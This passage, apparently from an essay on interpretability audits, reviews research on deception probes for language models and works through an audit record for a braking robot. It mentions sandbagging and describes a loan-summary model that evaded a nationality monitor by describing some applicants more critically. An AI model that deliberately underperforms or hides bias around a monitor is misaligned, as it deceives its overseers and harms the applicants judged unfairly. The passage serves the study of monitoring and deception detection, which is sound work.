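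Sometimes the information is present but the probe relies on the wrong part of it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on deceptive role-play and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two kinds of lies about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on each new dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The researchers then had a language model describe the main directions in the role-play data and judge which ones expressed something general about deception. Restricting the probe to those directions raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Good labels can therefore help build a better monitor, although the researchers didn't test whether the model itself used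 the selected directions.

In other cases, retraining the probe isn't enough. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order or translated them, then trained new probes on the altered text. Even these probes became less accurate as the text grew less like what the models had probably seen in training, so the researchers conclude that the models' internal states themselves separate true from false less clearly when the wording is unfamiliar.

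Good transfer can be misleading too. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. An auditor told that a probe works on new data should ask what that data has in common with the training data.

Some recent evidence is encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have a consistent truth direction, and that this consistency is closely related to how capable a model is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that informed the probes now monitoring for misuse in Google's public Gemini models. Earlier designs had trouble with long inputs, and the researchers needed both new designs and varied training data to make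 probes that worked broadly. They recommend combining probes with a language model instructed to look for misuse.

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved harm probes by adding an instruction after the user's message that told the model to classify the message, and taking the probe's reading at that instruction. On datasets left out of training, this raised the AUROC by up to about four percentage points. In the two models that clearly benefited, naming the classes A and B, with no meaning attached, worked about as well as naming them "malicious" and "benign", although the real names did help at very low false-alarm rates. David and Fomin, who work for a security company, therefore don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

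There may also be no reliable labels to test a deception probe against. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can't label an example as strategic deception without knowing what the model believes and wants. A model that says something false in a role-play may be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained this so firmly that they think the instruction had changed its belief. If so, Gemini was sincere, and a perfect lie detector should not have flagged its claim to be Qwen.

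Apart from the Gemini work, most of these numbers come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and they may not hold for the largest current systems. But they show why it is risky to call a classifier a "deception probe" when it has passed tests only on data like its training data.

### An audit record for the braking unit

The auditor can avoid many of these confusions if she keeps observations separate from interpretations. Her record for the robot might look like this.

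| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | The unit fires when something orange is ahead in a colour image. Tests covered vests, cones, a balloon, grey coats and empty streets. |
| Evidence of use | Setting the unit to 0 releases the brake at a cone. Setting it to 1 on an empty street makes the robot brake. Nothing else in the controller makes it brake for people. |
| Training history | 10,000 labelled frames: 1,000 with a pedestrian in an orange vest, and 9,000 with no pedestrian and nothing orange. No training since. |
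| Assumed function | To signal that a pedestrian is in the path. This comes from the company's stated use of the robot. |
| Content claim | "Pedestrian ahead" if content depends on what made braking successful, or "orange thing ahead" if it depends on what the unit can detect. Unsettled. |
| Known conflicts between proxy and target | Orange without a pedestrian: about 60 cones a day on the new route. Pedestrians without orange: about 380 a day. |

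The first three entries are enough to support the most urgent conclusions. The auditor can predict from the trigger condition and the evidence of use that the robot won't brake for a pedestrian in grey and will stop at cones. She can see from the training history that the controller's perfect score on the original frames is no evidence of how it responds to people in other clothes, and that the next training set should contain people without orange and orange things without people.

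To conclude that the company should keep the robot off public streets, she also needs the premise that the robot must not hit people. This requirement applies to the whole robot, so she can state it without deciding what any unit inside is for or what it represents. The list of conflicts needs a named target, but it doesn't need a theory of content either. She should update the list for every new route, because the numbers depend on what people there wear.

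She needs the fourth entry if she wants to say that the unit is failing at its job. The warehouse that uses the same controller on its trolleys could copy the first three entries word for word but would have to rewrite the fourth. Only the statement that the robot mistook a cone for a person depends on the fifth entry. An accident report that includes this statement should make clear which assumption it depends on.

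The same form works for a monitor. For Kumar's original probe, the trigger condition would be roughly "the model has instructions to deceive, and none to answer in an unusual style". The training history would note that instructions were the only difference between honest and deceptive examples. An auditor could conclude from these two entries that the probe shouldn't be the only check on whether an answer is true. If the content claim said "the model is lying", the list of conflicts would have to include every case in which the model ignored the instruction and told the truth.

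### Could auditors do without content?

Perhaps auditors should leave out the entry on content if the most urgent conclusions don't depend on it. The final commenter on the dialogue roughly agrees. Researchers who study the inside of a model want to know what it will do, so that they can fix it or show that it won't do something dangerous. If a state fires wrongly and the model acts on it, they need to know that the state fired and what the model did. In the commenter's view, no single meaning is the right one, and descriptions only have to cover the model's behaviour.

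Smith and colleagues consider a similar approach to deception. Auditors could measure whether a model behaves differently when it has stronger hints that someone is testing it, or flag every false statement regardless of what the model believes. They think this might be more productive in practice, though it would no longer be deception detection. It seems to be enough in their example of flattery, where developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users and train it to do so less, without deciding whether flattery is deception.

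The opponents of content seem largely right about the simple braking unit, because claims about its content add nothing to the auditor's predictions. Such claims would help her more with a controller that keeps track of things it can't currently see.

Suppose a pedestrian behind a parked van turns back unseen, and the robot that keeps track of such people slows down, sounds its horn and then takes a longer route. A purely behavioural report would list three faults, and an engineer might respond by weakening the link between the internal state and the brake. This would stop the needless slowing, but it would also make the robot drive too fast past vans that do hide someone. If the state means "pedestrian behind the van", one false state explains all three actions. The better repair is to make the state fade when nobody comes out, and to keep its link to the brake unchanged.

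An opponent could accurately describe all this causally, as a state that begins when someone walks behind a van, lasts for a while and affects the brake, the horn and the route. But to decide which occurrences of the state to get rid of, the engineer also has to compare the state with whether someone is still behind the van. The opponent can call this a design requirement instead of content, but the engineer would use it in much the same way.

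Explanations also matter when a controller may be evading a check. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that deliberately favoured certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. An auditor could detect the discrimination from the summaries alone and withdraw the model, but choosing a repair is harder because it depends on why the model behaves this way. If the model only has a reflex to describe some groups harshly, training on fair examples may be enough. If it represents what the monitor looks for and plans around it, a better monitor may just lead it to hide the same bias another way. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler explanation is true here, but say someone would have to investigate.

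They also caution that such claims can only be so precise. Someone who has forgotten a keycard may believe that it is at home, with no further fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. An auditor can accept the same vagueness in a controller. For the robot beside the van, it makes no difference whether the state means "pedestrian" or "person", because the engineer would make the same repair either way.
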